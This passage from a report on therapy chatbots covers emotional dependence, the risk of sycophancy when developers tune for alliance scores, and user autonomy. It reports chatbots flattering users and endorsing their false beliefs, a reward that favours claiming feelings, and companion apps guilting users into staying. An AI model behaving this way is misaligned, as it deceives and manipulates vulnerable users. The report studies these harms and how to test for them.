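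Even the assigned comparisons need some care, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for time spent, which the assigned version affected. People assigned the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. The table therefore compares people who talked for equally long. An analysis without this adjustment would show what happens when a developer switches users from text to voice, and the engaging voice would look less protective in it if longer conversations increase dependence.

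The averages were low throughout. Emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 when the researchers first measured it, after the first week. Loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season could have caused the drop.

In an exploratory analysis, people who trusted ChatGPT more at the end were also more emotionally dependent on it (β = 0.13), while people who thought it showed concern for them had more contact with other people (β = 0.05). Both feelings would raise a score for the bond part of the alliance, although trust was associated with a worse outcome and perceived concern with a better one.

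### What people do when nobody assigns anything

The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), looked at ordinary use. The researchers used language models to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support, and no person read the conversations. They also received 4,076 survey responses from users of ChatGPT's voice mode, 1,743 of them from exceptionally heavy users.

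Most conversations were neutral or practical, and a small group of users accounted for a large share of the emotional ones. Heavy users were only slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, and most people in both groups did not. An average over all users would therefore be a poor measure of dependence in the few for whom it might be a problem.

The two studies also show that when users choose between voice and text, comparing the two can give a misleading picture of how voice affects emotion. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 ordinary conversations, most emotional cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. But when Fang and colleagues assigned people to voice or text, the text conversations contained the most emotional cues. The most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. The trial's daily prompts may also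 have played a part, since most participants did not pick their own topics.

### Making the model more or less friendly

Kirk and colleagues came closer to isolating the relationship itself. They made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from strongly relationship-avoiding to strongly relationship-seeking. To do this, they used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its replies in a chosen direction. At the relationship-seeking end, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed life experiences and showed a personal interest in the user, while at the relationship-avoiding end it was cold and formal.

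They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of the five versions, to emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Participants talked with it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who started the conversations, 91% finished. These are the average differences between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, in points on scales from 0 to 100:

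| Outcome | Difference | Nearest part of the alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Bond |
| Liking the model | +5.4 | Bond |
| Finding it helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | Task |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 | None |
| Reliance on it | +2.7 | Partly task |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | None |

The friendlier versions made people sadder about stopping but no more likely to find the model useful. They also did not improve emotional health. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval -0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but a very small benefit. A developer with only an alliance questionnaire would probably have seen a higher bond score and counted it as an improvement. The participants were not in treatment, so friendliness might still help patients do their exercises.

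The scores also moved in opposite directions over time, with feeling understood falling by 1.7 points a week across all versions and sadness about stopping rising by 1.9. Both trends were steeper for the friendlier versions. A weekly bond score might therefore have suggested that the relationship was weakening while people were becoming more attached. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the model, so part of it may have been an ordinary reaction to something ending.

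Attachment peaked with the moderately relationship-seeking version of the model and was lower with the most relationship-seeking one. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was slightly less relationship-seeking than the version at the peak. Memory of earlier conversations made little difference. Discussing emotional topics had a larger effect on reliance (+8.6 points) than the model's relationship-seeking did, and people who discussed these topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy (-0.06 standard deviations).

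That last result may not mean that emotional conversations did harm. In a separate study, 1,506 people talked with the model once and came back a month later. Compared with them, the people who discussed emotions were no worse off, and those who debated policy were better off. However, participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies. The policy group's advantage is also reported as 0.09 with a confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.25, which is so lopsided that one of these figures is probably a misprint.

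At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Those who said goodbye had reported much more separation distress than the others (65.6 versus 35.9). But goodbyes were also fairly common with the coldest version, and 16% of the people who said goodbye to it felt worse afterwards. A goodbye is harder to fake than a questionnaire answer, but it can come from politeness or a wish for closure as well as from attachment.

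The friendlier versions also made people see AI in general as more conscious, by 11 points. This further complicates the bond items, because a user who comes to believe that a chatbot has feelings can more easily agree that it "likes me", and the score can rise even if the chatbot is no better at helping.

### When the instructions ask for a relationship

The largest reported rise in attachment comes from a smaller study. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to use ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day. Another 60 people used AI as they normally would. Over five weeks, agreement with the statement that they felt attached to the AI rose by 33 percentage points more in the active group than in the comparison group, and perceived empathy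 rose by 26 points more.

The comparison with ordinary use is valuable because neither of the larger trials randomly assigned anyone to ordinary use. But one of the suggested activities was to try to build a friendship or a deep emotional relationship with the AI, and people who had spent a month following such suggestions might well report feeling attached. In addition, the active group rated its assigned chatbot, while the others rated AI in general. The study also recruited lonely people in the hope of a larger effect, so 33 points is a poor guide to the effect on typical users.

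In all of these studies, the researchers required a minimum amount of use. This makes the groups comparable, but it also hides one of the main signs of dependence, which is using something more than one wants to. A participant who opens the app every day because the study pays for it looks the same in the data as one who can't stop.

### Grief when a chatbot changes or forgets

Users' reactions to losing a chatbot, or the version of it they knew, give evidence about the bond that a questionnaire can't. Before writing their scale, Chen, Xue and colleagues interviewed 52 people who had emotional relationships with AI, 35 of which were romantic. Thirty-three described negative reactions to the AI being unavailable or losing its memory. Twenty-five described losing their shared history as a deep grief or a traumatic separation, and ten were willing to train a new version from scratch.

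These figures can't show how common grief is, because the researchers recruited only people who already had such a relationship. The interviewers also asked people to imagine losing their chat history, so some were predicting how they would react to a loss rather than describing one. In Phang and colleagues' broader ChatGPT survey, heavy users reported only slightly more distress than others at changes to the model's voice or personality.

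Grief of this kind can come from a strong alliance, a strong attachment or both. A client whose therapist retires may be sad and still continue the work with someone else. The user's later behavior is therefore more informative than the sadness alone. An evaluator can measure separation distress before and after a chatbot's model is replaced. Two weeks later, the evaluator can ask whether users have gone back to their exercises, found help elsewhere or stopped sleeping properly.

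### Alliance and overattachment on Reddit

Posts on Reddit provide evidence from people who were not taking part in a study. Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026), in *Like a Therapist, But Not*, collected 5,126 posts about using AI for emotional support or therapy from 47 mental health communities. Language models coded each post for the three parts of the alliance and for whether the writer felt positive or negative about the AI. The researchers then calculated Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one:

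| Part of the alliance | Posts | Association with sentiment (V) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 2,414 | 0.93 |
| Goal | 1,954 | 0.79 |
| Bond | 855 | 0.12 |

The figure for tasks partly reflects how posts were classified. A post counted as aligned on tasks if the AI was helping with something therapeutic, such as coping or journaling, and people are nearly always positive about something that helps them. The weak result for the bond is more informative, because a post counted as describing a strong bond if the writer felt supported, understood or safe, and one would expect such people to be positive too.

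Many posts that described a strong bond were negative in sentiment, and these often described overattachment, including addiction and emotional dependence. Dependence was also the most common concern across all posts, especially among people who used AI for companionship. Posts in which all three parts of the alliance were poor were also more common among these users.

The model's coding was good but imperfect. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.78 for the bond, 0.71 for tasks and 0.64 for goals on 100 posts that people had also labelled. People are also more likely to post about an experience that delighted or frightened them than about an ordinary one, and a single post can't show whether the bond came before the dependence. Still, the three parts rank in the same order as in internet-based therapy, where the bond predicts benefit least.

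### Is "addiction" the right word?

A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found that the 12 studies it covered do not establish true attachment or addiction. Yang and Oshio, who use the term "attachment" themselves, also warn that assuming an attachment to AI can be hasty. Fear of abandonment is central to anxious attachment between people, but a chatbot is always available and can't decide to leave. In Yang and Oshio's pilot, far more people wanted AI's advice than wanted its company when upset.

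This argument is strong for a general assistant but weaker for a companion whose memory or personality can disappear overnight. People who told interviewers they grieved after a reset had, in effect, been left by their companion. Seeking comfort from one particular chatbot and being distressed by its loss is close to what attachment means, even if a software update caused the loss.

"Addiction" is harder to defend, because it normally means that someone has lost control and continues despite harm, and none of the trials has shown this. In Fang and colleagues' trial, problematic use averaged 1.20 after the first week, close to the bottom of the scale. Kirk and colleagues point out that larger doses usually deepen an addiction, whereas their most relationship-seeking model put people off. They suggest that heavy use is more likely to cause harm by taking time away from better activities.

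The same trial also gives the best reason to take the worry seriously. Kirk and colleagues grouped participants by whether their liking for the model and their sadness about stopping rose or fell. In 23%, sadness rose while liking fell, a pattern that resembles the early stages of addiction, in which people want something more while enjoying it less. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern. When the conversations were also emotional, it was about one more for every 11.

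But the pattern describes the direction of two trends over four weeks. A person whose sadness rose slightly when the study ended and whose liking dipped slightly would fit it, even if their sleep, work and friendships were unharmed. It would be fairer to describe 23% of participants as "wanting more, liking less" than as developing a dependency. However, the trials can't show that chatbot addiction doesn't exist, because a month of short, supervised conversations in a general population was unlikely to reveal severe cases.

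An evaluator does not have to settle the dispute over addiction to report that separation distress rose by 6 points or that users saw their friends less often. A high score on a five-item form is not enough for a diagnosis, which would require an interview about control and harm.

### What to ask beside the alliance form

A study of a therapy chatbot could add a few short measures to its schedule without making the questionnaires much longer:

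| What to find out | Measure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Whether stopping is distressing | The separation distress item from Kirk and colleagues | Weekly |
| Whether users rely on it emotionally | The five-item scale from Wei and colleagues | Weeks 1, 4 and 8 |
| Whether it replaces people | A standard questionnaire on contact with family and friends | Start, weeks 4 and 8 |
| Whether use is under control | "Did you use it more than you meant to this week?" | Weekly |
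| How much people choose to use it | Logs, with no required minimum | Continuously |

Contact with other people is the most important addition because it can show harm that the user hasn't noticed or doesn't mind. Farid might deny being distressed by outages, but he would have to report that he no longer sees his friends. This contact should be measured with a questionnaire that doesn't mention the chatbot, so that fondness for the bot can't affect the answers.

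A rise in the bond from 3.8 to 4.1 is reassuring if separation distress and contact with friends stay the same. If distress rises and contact falls, the higher bond is a reason to read transcripts and talk to users. Researchers should compare these changes with those in a comparison group, because people also see less of their friends in January for reasons unrelated to the AI. Since problems are likely to be concentrated in a small group, researchers should report the share of users with high dependence scores as well as the average. They should choose the threshold for a high score before seeing the data and avoid presenting it as a diagnostic cutoff.

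The most direct test is a planned pause. Users who aren't in crisis and have other support could agree to go without the chatbot for three days, then report how they felt and what they did instead. Eva would probably phone her sister. Farid might find the pause unbearable or might sleep better, and researchers couldn't predict which from his bond score.

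## When a system is tuned to raise the score: effects on honesty

A developer who can measure the alliance may want to raise it, either by training the chatbot on the scores or by keeping whichever version scores best. When nobody is trying to raise the score, a high rating partly reflects good help, but tuning favours anything that raises ratings, including flattery. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people make it a target.

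### How praise raises the average

Suppose a therapy chatbot has the first set of WAI-SR scores below, and its developer tries two changes in separate tests:

| Version | Bond | Goal | Task | Mean of 12 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.37 |
| More agreement and praise | 4.4 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.57 |
| Exercises that fit the user better | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.57 |

Praise raises each of the four bond items by 0.6, so the mean rises by 4 × 0.6 ÷ 12 = 0.2. Better exercises raise the mean by the same amount through the four task items. A developer who looks only at the mean can't tell the two changes apart, and praise is much easier to add. It takes one line in the chatbot's instructions, whereas better exercises require the chatbot to learn and remember what the user wants.

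Publishing the subscale scores would show the difference in this example, but it isn't a complete safeguard. A chatbot that calls every goal excellent may also raise scores on the goal items, and users who like a chatbot tend to rate everything about it more highly.

The risk to honesty is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. If agreement raises the score, tuning will encourage it even when the user is wrong.

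### Preference Tree Optimization

*Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct attempt to train for alliance. The method was tried on motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change. GPT-3.5 plays patients who want help with smoking or obesity, and the AI therapist is built on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. At each turn, the therapist produces several possible replies, and the method simulates up to five further messages after each one. GPT-3.5 also acts as judge, answering two questionnaires about each continuation, one on satisfaction and one called "working alliance". The replies with the highest and lowest average scores become a training pair, and training makes the therapist more likely to produce replies like the higher-scoring one.

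The questionnaire scores served as the reward. Over seven rounds of training, the alliance score rose from 3.39 to 3.78 and the satisfaction score from 3.52 to 4.19.

The 17 "alliance" items cover things such as whether the therapist seemed relaxed, did not judge the patient and made the patient feel close to it. None covers whether therapist and patient agree on goals or tasks, so the items don't measure the alliance in Bordin's sense. On two items, the therapist scores higher for sharing its feelings and for letting the patient know when it was happy or sad. An AI can score well on these by describing feelings it may not have, so part of the reward encourages it to mislead patients about itself. The satisfaction questionnaire comes closer to measuring agreement on tasks, since it covers whether the chat helped with motivation and taught anything relevant to everyday life.

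Baruch and colleagues did not test whether training made the therapist less honest. They also can't show that it became a better therapist, because the same judge provided both the training signal and the final scores. Some of the gain may come from learning to hold a conversation at all, since Llama 2 7B had not been trained to follow instructions. Baruch and colleagues acknowledge that a therapist could learn to raise its scores through superficial features, and they report only a moderate correlation between the judge's scores and human assessments.

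### Other targets

Most developers who want a stronger alliance use gentler methods. CanRelax's designers wrote friendly lines for Lumy, and Wang and colleagues used users' alliance ratings to compare four versions of their chatbot for family caregivers. Picking the best of four versions leaves much less room for flattery than repeated rounds of training.

Others train on something else. *TherapyGym* (2026) describes a reward based on nine skills from a rating scale for cognitive therapy. A model rates each skill from 0 to 6 over a ten-turn conversation, and the reward is:

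reward = (sum of the nine ratings) ÷ 6 − 0.1 × (number of types of safety failure)

Compliments alone should raise skill ratings less than bond ratings. However, one extra point on one skill adds about 0.17 to the reward, more than a safety failure subtracts. A therapist could therefore earn a higher reward by becoming slightly more skilful and less safe.

Training on user approval is more common than either approach. Users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and training makes popular kinds of reply more likely. Users rate a single reply with these buttons, whereas they rate the relationship in an alliance questionnaire. But someone who enjoys being agreed with may well reward agreement in both, so the problems with training on approval may also arise when training on alliance.

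### Why OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

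OpenAI launched the update after automated tests looked good and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its launch checks and trusted the users' reactions. Those users would probably have given the new version good scores on an alliance questionnaire too. OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A developer who tunes a therapy chatbot on alliance scores from the first week could easily make the same mistake.

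### Training a model to be warmer

A developer might train a chatbot to sound warm instead of using ratings, since warmth is much of what the bond items measure. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how this affects accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while keeping the meaning. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions with checkable answers.

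The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the original models on average. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which must describe particular models or conditions. On medical questions the increase was 8.6 points. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 12.1 points when the user expressed both an emotion and a wrong belief. In one example, a user who feels down and thinks the Earth is flat receives sympathy and is told that they are right. People often turn to a therapy chatbot when they are sad and believe something untrue about themselves, so these conditions matter more for therapy than the plain questions do.

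Further training can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so further training alone doesn't explain the warm models' loss of accuracy. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test, so a developer who ran only those tests would miss the problem.

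The result depends partly on what counts as warmth. The rewritten replies were not only empathetic and informal but also validating, and it isn't very surprising that a model trained to validate people also validates their mistakes. When the researchers instead asked for warmth in the model's instructions, the drop in accuracy was smaller and less consistent. So this kind of warmth can reduce honesty, but making a chatbot warm in another way might not.

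### Do people reward agreement?

Tuning on users' ratings encourages sycophancy only if users prefer it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that users often do. The researchers began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers decide who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer of every post, but eleven AI models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

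In a later experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned them to a version that approved of their actions or one that disapproved. These are the differences, in points on scales that run up to 7:

| Outcome | Approving minus disapproving version |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 |
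| Willingness to repair the relationship | -0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +0.43 |
| Trust in its moral character | +0.45 |
| Intention to use it again | +0.61 |

The approving version made people less willing to apologise or change, yet they trusted it more, and trust is part of the bond. They would probably also have given it a higher alliance score, though the experiment did not include an alliance questionnaire. It measured only whether people intended to return, which is not enough to show the dependence mentioned in the paper's title.

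The comparison also exaggerates the appeal of flattery over honesty, because neither version had to judge what the user had actually done. In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the approving version had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other version had instructions to treat them as the opposite. A counsellor who condemned every client would lose their trust without being more honest than one who praised every client.

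*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants stated which way they were leaning before they talked with a chatbot. An ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. Although the ordinary chatbot favored each person's leaning, it brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, so slanted advice can still contain useful information.

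The two experiments' results are compatible if people like a moderate amount of agreement. Cheng and colleagues compared roughly the usual amount with constant disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual amount with more. Flattery would then raise an alliance score only up to a point, much as attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial peaked with a moderately relationship-seeking model. The problem would be limited but not solved, because people were already less willing to repair a relationship after the usual amount of agreement than after constant disapproval.

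### What users don't notice

People can also give good ratings to agreement they haven't noticed. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 reply to 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. It answered each post once with no special role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other models then rated how much each reply soothed the writer, offered another way of seeing the situation (reframing) or agreed with the writer's account of who or what was to blame (endorsement). These are the changes from the replies with no special role, in standard deviations:

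| Behaviour | As a friend | As a therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframing | -0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorsement | +0.21 | -0.10 |

Ninety-four people without clinical training then read some of the replies and rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. When two clinically trained raters both marked a form of endorsement as present, most of the untrained raters noticed it in only 60% of cases. A developer who relied on the untrained raters' ratings would have no reason to prefer the therapist's style, even though it questioned people's interpretations more.

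The 60% comes from only 30 cases, and the trained raters often disagreed about endorsement. The untrained raters were reading replies to strangers, so they may have been less tempted by agreement than the writers would have been. Endorsement is also sometimes justified, because the writer really has been mistreated. Still, Chi and colleagues give a good reason to measure agreement separately from how supported people feel.

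### How current models score

Some older tests for sycophancy have become too easy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a sycophancy rate of 0% in 22 of 24 results from small and mid-sized GPT and Claude models. But on a small test of advice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 validated users 80% of the time with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, compared with 30% for people. Models have mostly stopped agreeing with obvious falsehoods in a single exchange, but longer conversations about personal matters are still a problem.

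*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in conversations of five user messages and five replies. A simulated user argues for a claim or a plan and keeps pressing it in response to the model's replies. In one scenario, someone anxious about a performance review wants help to justify manipulating test data. A judge model scores sycophancy separately from coldness, which includes ignoring feelings the user has shared.

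With ordinary instructions, the models failed on sycophancy in 26% to 64% of the test conversations. The most common failure was to drop a well-supported position when the user insisted without new evidence. Of the failures, 94% came after the first reply, which is why single-question tests miss them. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy. They also wrote two candidates for each scenario, and if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, failed only one, they kept that one.

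They then tried two sets of instructions, one that asked only for accuracy and one that asked for both accuracy and warmth. These are the failure rates for two of the models:

| Model and instructions | Sycophantic | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy only | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | Under 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
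| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy only | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | Under 1% |

The combined instructions cut sycophancy by more than half without making the models less warm. The researchers had adjusted the instructions to do well on their own test, so they may work less well elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot can be more honest without losing warmth.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

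### Can a strong alliance require honesty?

Some of this evidence supports a more hopeful argument that tuning for a real alliance would make a chatbot more candid. Two parties can't agree on a goal if one of them hides its doubts. For example, the therapist in the session about the "damned silly" diary strengthened the alliance by turning down the client's offer to obey. Therapists also use a strong bond to raise things that a client would not accept from a stranger.

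In human therapy, clients tend to do better when they and their therapist repair ruptures in their alliance. This is a correlation, and clients who manage a repair might have done well anyway. But if repair does help, Cadena and colleagues are right to worry about chatbots that avoid every disagreement. *MindEval* (2025), a test of AI mental health support, gives its top mark for maintaining the alliance only if the AI notices and repairs ruptures, keeps a consistent stance and guards against dependency.

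The hopeful argument describes the alliance convincingly, but it is less convincing as a prediction of what training on a questionnaire would produce. Much depends on when users answer. Suppose an honest objection lowers a user's score by 0.3 this week and raises it by 0.2 in each of the next three weeks. The objection raises the month's total by 0.3 points, but a chatbot trained on this week's score learns to avoid it. Preference Tree Optimization had higher alliance scores with five simulated messages of look-ahead than with none, but five messages might be too few for a patient to find out that the therapist was right, even if they are enough for the patient to calm down.

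It is unclear whether users would forgive the objection. Cheng and colleagues studied one conversation, Chi and colleagues studied only first replies, and Pulipaka and colleagues simulated users within a single conversation. Kirk and colleagues followed people for four weeks but varied the model's relationship-seeking behavior, not its candor. None of these experiments shows that an alliance with an AI survives honest disagreement over several sessions. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, but they don't know whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty.

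### Tests to run before using the score as a target

A developer should run honesty tests on the chatbot before and after tuning, and reject any version that does worse by more than a margin set in advance. This is safer than adding an honesty term to the reward, where a large enough gain in alliance could offset a loss of honesty, as with the safety penalty in *TherapyGym*. The developer should also keep the tests out of training. Pulipaka and colleagues warn that a model trained on their judge's scores would learn to satisfy the judge, another example of Goodhart's law.

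The easiest test to automate is planting false beliefs in the user's messages. The tester writes questions with known answers that suit the chatbot's work, such as whether it is safe to stop an antidepressant suddenly. Each question comes in a neutral version, one in which the user states a wrong belief, and one in which the user states that belief and is also sad. When the chatbot answers correctly, the simulated user pushes back. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses four increasingly strong rebuttals, from a simple contradiction to one with a citation, and counts how often a model abandons a correct answer. Some simulated users should be right and offer good evidence, because otherwise a chatbot that never changes its mind would pass. To detect a rise in errors from 10% to 15%, the tester needs about 700 questions for each version of the chatbot.

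If people use a chatbot for weeks, tests should also bring up the false belief again in later sessions, with memory switched on. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. A chatbot that stored "my family has always hated me" as a fact could repeat it long after the argument that prompted it.

Requests for harmful reassurance test whether a chatbot can be both kind and honest, which fact questions can't test. A user with social anxiety might ask the chatbot to agree that skipping a friend's wedding was the healthy choice, or someone with a drinking problem might want to hear that one glass won't matter. A good reply is kind about the fear and honest about the plan. Raters should score these two qualities separately, and at least some raters should have clinical training, given how much endorsement untrained raters missed. Human raters could also borrow a simple check from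 Pulipaka and colleagues' judge, which finds the sentence that most favours what the user wanted to hear, then checks whether the advice would change without it. If it would, the reassurance is part of the advice rather than just a polite phrase.

The last test measures whether users' alliance with the chatbot survives a justified disagreement, so it needs real users. The developer waits until a user proposes something unhelpful but not dangerous, such as dropping an exercise after one bad day. Half of the users, chosen at random, get a chatbot that objects, explains why and works out an alternative with them. The other half get an equally friendly chatbot that accepts the plan. Everyone completes the WAI-SR in the week before, the day after and three weeks later, and the developer also counts how many users leave each group. If scores vary as much as they did in CanRelax, about 160 people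 per group would have to finish to give a good chance of ruling out a lasting drop of more than 0.2 points.

If scores fall the day after the chatbot raises an objection and recover within three weeks, the developer can still use the later score as a target, but not the earlier one. If scores stay low even though the objection was right and users are doing better, then raising the score would mean training the chatbot to withhold such objections.

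## Checking that users stay free to disagree and to leave

Someone in therapy can change the goal, turn down an exercise or stop coming. Chatbot users need the same freedom, and a developer can test whether they have it. Autonomy here means that users set the goals, know what the system is, can reject its advice, keep other sources of help, and can stop without pressure. A strong alliance can support each of these conditions or weaken it:

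| Condition | How to test it | A strong alliance helps if | It does harm if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users set the goals | Ask users for their goal and compare it with the one the bot is working on | They feel able to change it | They go along with the bot to keep things pleasant |
| They know what the system is | Ask what it remembers, who can read the chat and whether it has feelings | They feel comfortable asking | Its warmth convinces them that it needs them |
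| They can reject advice | Have the bot suggest something unsuitable and count refusals | Saying no feels safe | Saying no feels like a betrayal |
| They keep other help | Measure contact with friends, family and clinicians | They practise hard conversations with it, then have them | They have those conversations only with the bot |
| They can stop without pressure | Say goodbye, cancel and delete the account, and record what happens | They leave knowing they can return | They stay out of guilt |

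Alliance questionnaires address only the freedom to disagree, and only through the user's impression of it. The WAI-SR has no item about what would happen if the user said no.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Many people say goodbye to software even though they could just close the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users said goodbye in about 12% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

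The researchers then tested how six popular apps respond when a user leaves. GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times per app, and two of the researchers sorted the replies. On five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37%) put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The rate was 13.5% for Chai and 59% for PolyBuzz. About a third of these replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In others, the companion claimed to be hurt or described physically holding the user back.

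The sixth app, a wellness chatbot called Flourish, produced no such reply in 200 attempts. By itself, that makes a true rate above about 1.5% unlikely, at least after a short conversation. (The paper's abstract gives 37% as the rate for all 1,200 goodbyes, but with Flourish included it is 31%.)

To find out whether the pressure works, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults talk with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie's reply was either neutral or one of five manipulative ones, chosen at random. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, with a slightly different neutral reply, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app:

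| Jessie's reply | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| There is "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Jessie needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

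Promising "one more thing" kept people longest. People recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it did not make them more inclined to quit, so a developer who tracked only cancellations would have no reason to remove it.

Curiosity explained much of why people kept talking after a "one more thing" reply, and anger helped explain why they answered the other manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which someone had answered a manipulative reply. In 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and 43% of the people were polite about it.

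The effect is up to 14 times more engagement according to the abstract, and nearly 16 times as many messages according to the means in the table. In absolute terms, participants stayed about 80 seconds longer, and anyone who asks what the "one more thing" is has to send at least one message. But these were paid participants who had met Jessie only 15 minutes earlier. Someone who has talked with the same companion every night for a year might find a plea harder to refuse.

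A developer can easily repeat this test on a therapy chatbot, using both new accounts and accounts with weeks of stored memory. As an exception, if a user has just mentioned suicide, the bot should ask whether they are safe before letting them go. The test should also cover notifications and the cancellation process, because most conversations end without a goodbye.

Users can find it hard to leave for good even when nobody pressures them to stay. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when an update changes their companion's personality. Letting users download their conversations and their list of goals would make it easier to move to another service or to a therapist.

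### Does rapport make advice harder to refuse?

If rapport makes a chatbot more persuasive, that isn't necessarily a problem, since therapists rely on rapport too, but it becomes a problem if users stop distinguishing good advice from bad.

De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted and complied more with human-like software agents. Their third experiment tested whether a longer acquaintance adds to this. They randomly assigned 1,160 people to talk with the companion for 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye, and to get either a neutral reply or a manipulative one ("one more thing"). The manipulative reply again kept people longer, but the length of the earlier conversation made no detectable difference.

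So this tactic doesn't need much rapport. But the experiment can't show that rapport is harmless, because ten more minutes with a stranger hardly build an alliance, and curiosity about an unfinished sentence doesn't depend on trust. Guilt probably does depend on trust, and De Freitas and colleagues suggest that tactics based on guilt or obligation might grow stronger over longer and more intimate relationships.

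Cheng and colleagues' experiment on flattery is consistent with the worry that trust makes users easier to persuade. But the chatbot's approval could have made people more trusting and, separately, less willing to apologise.

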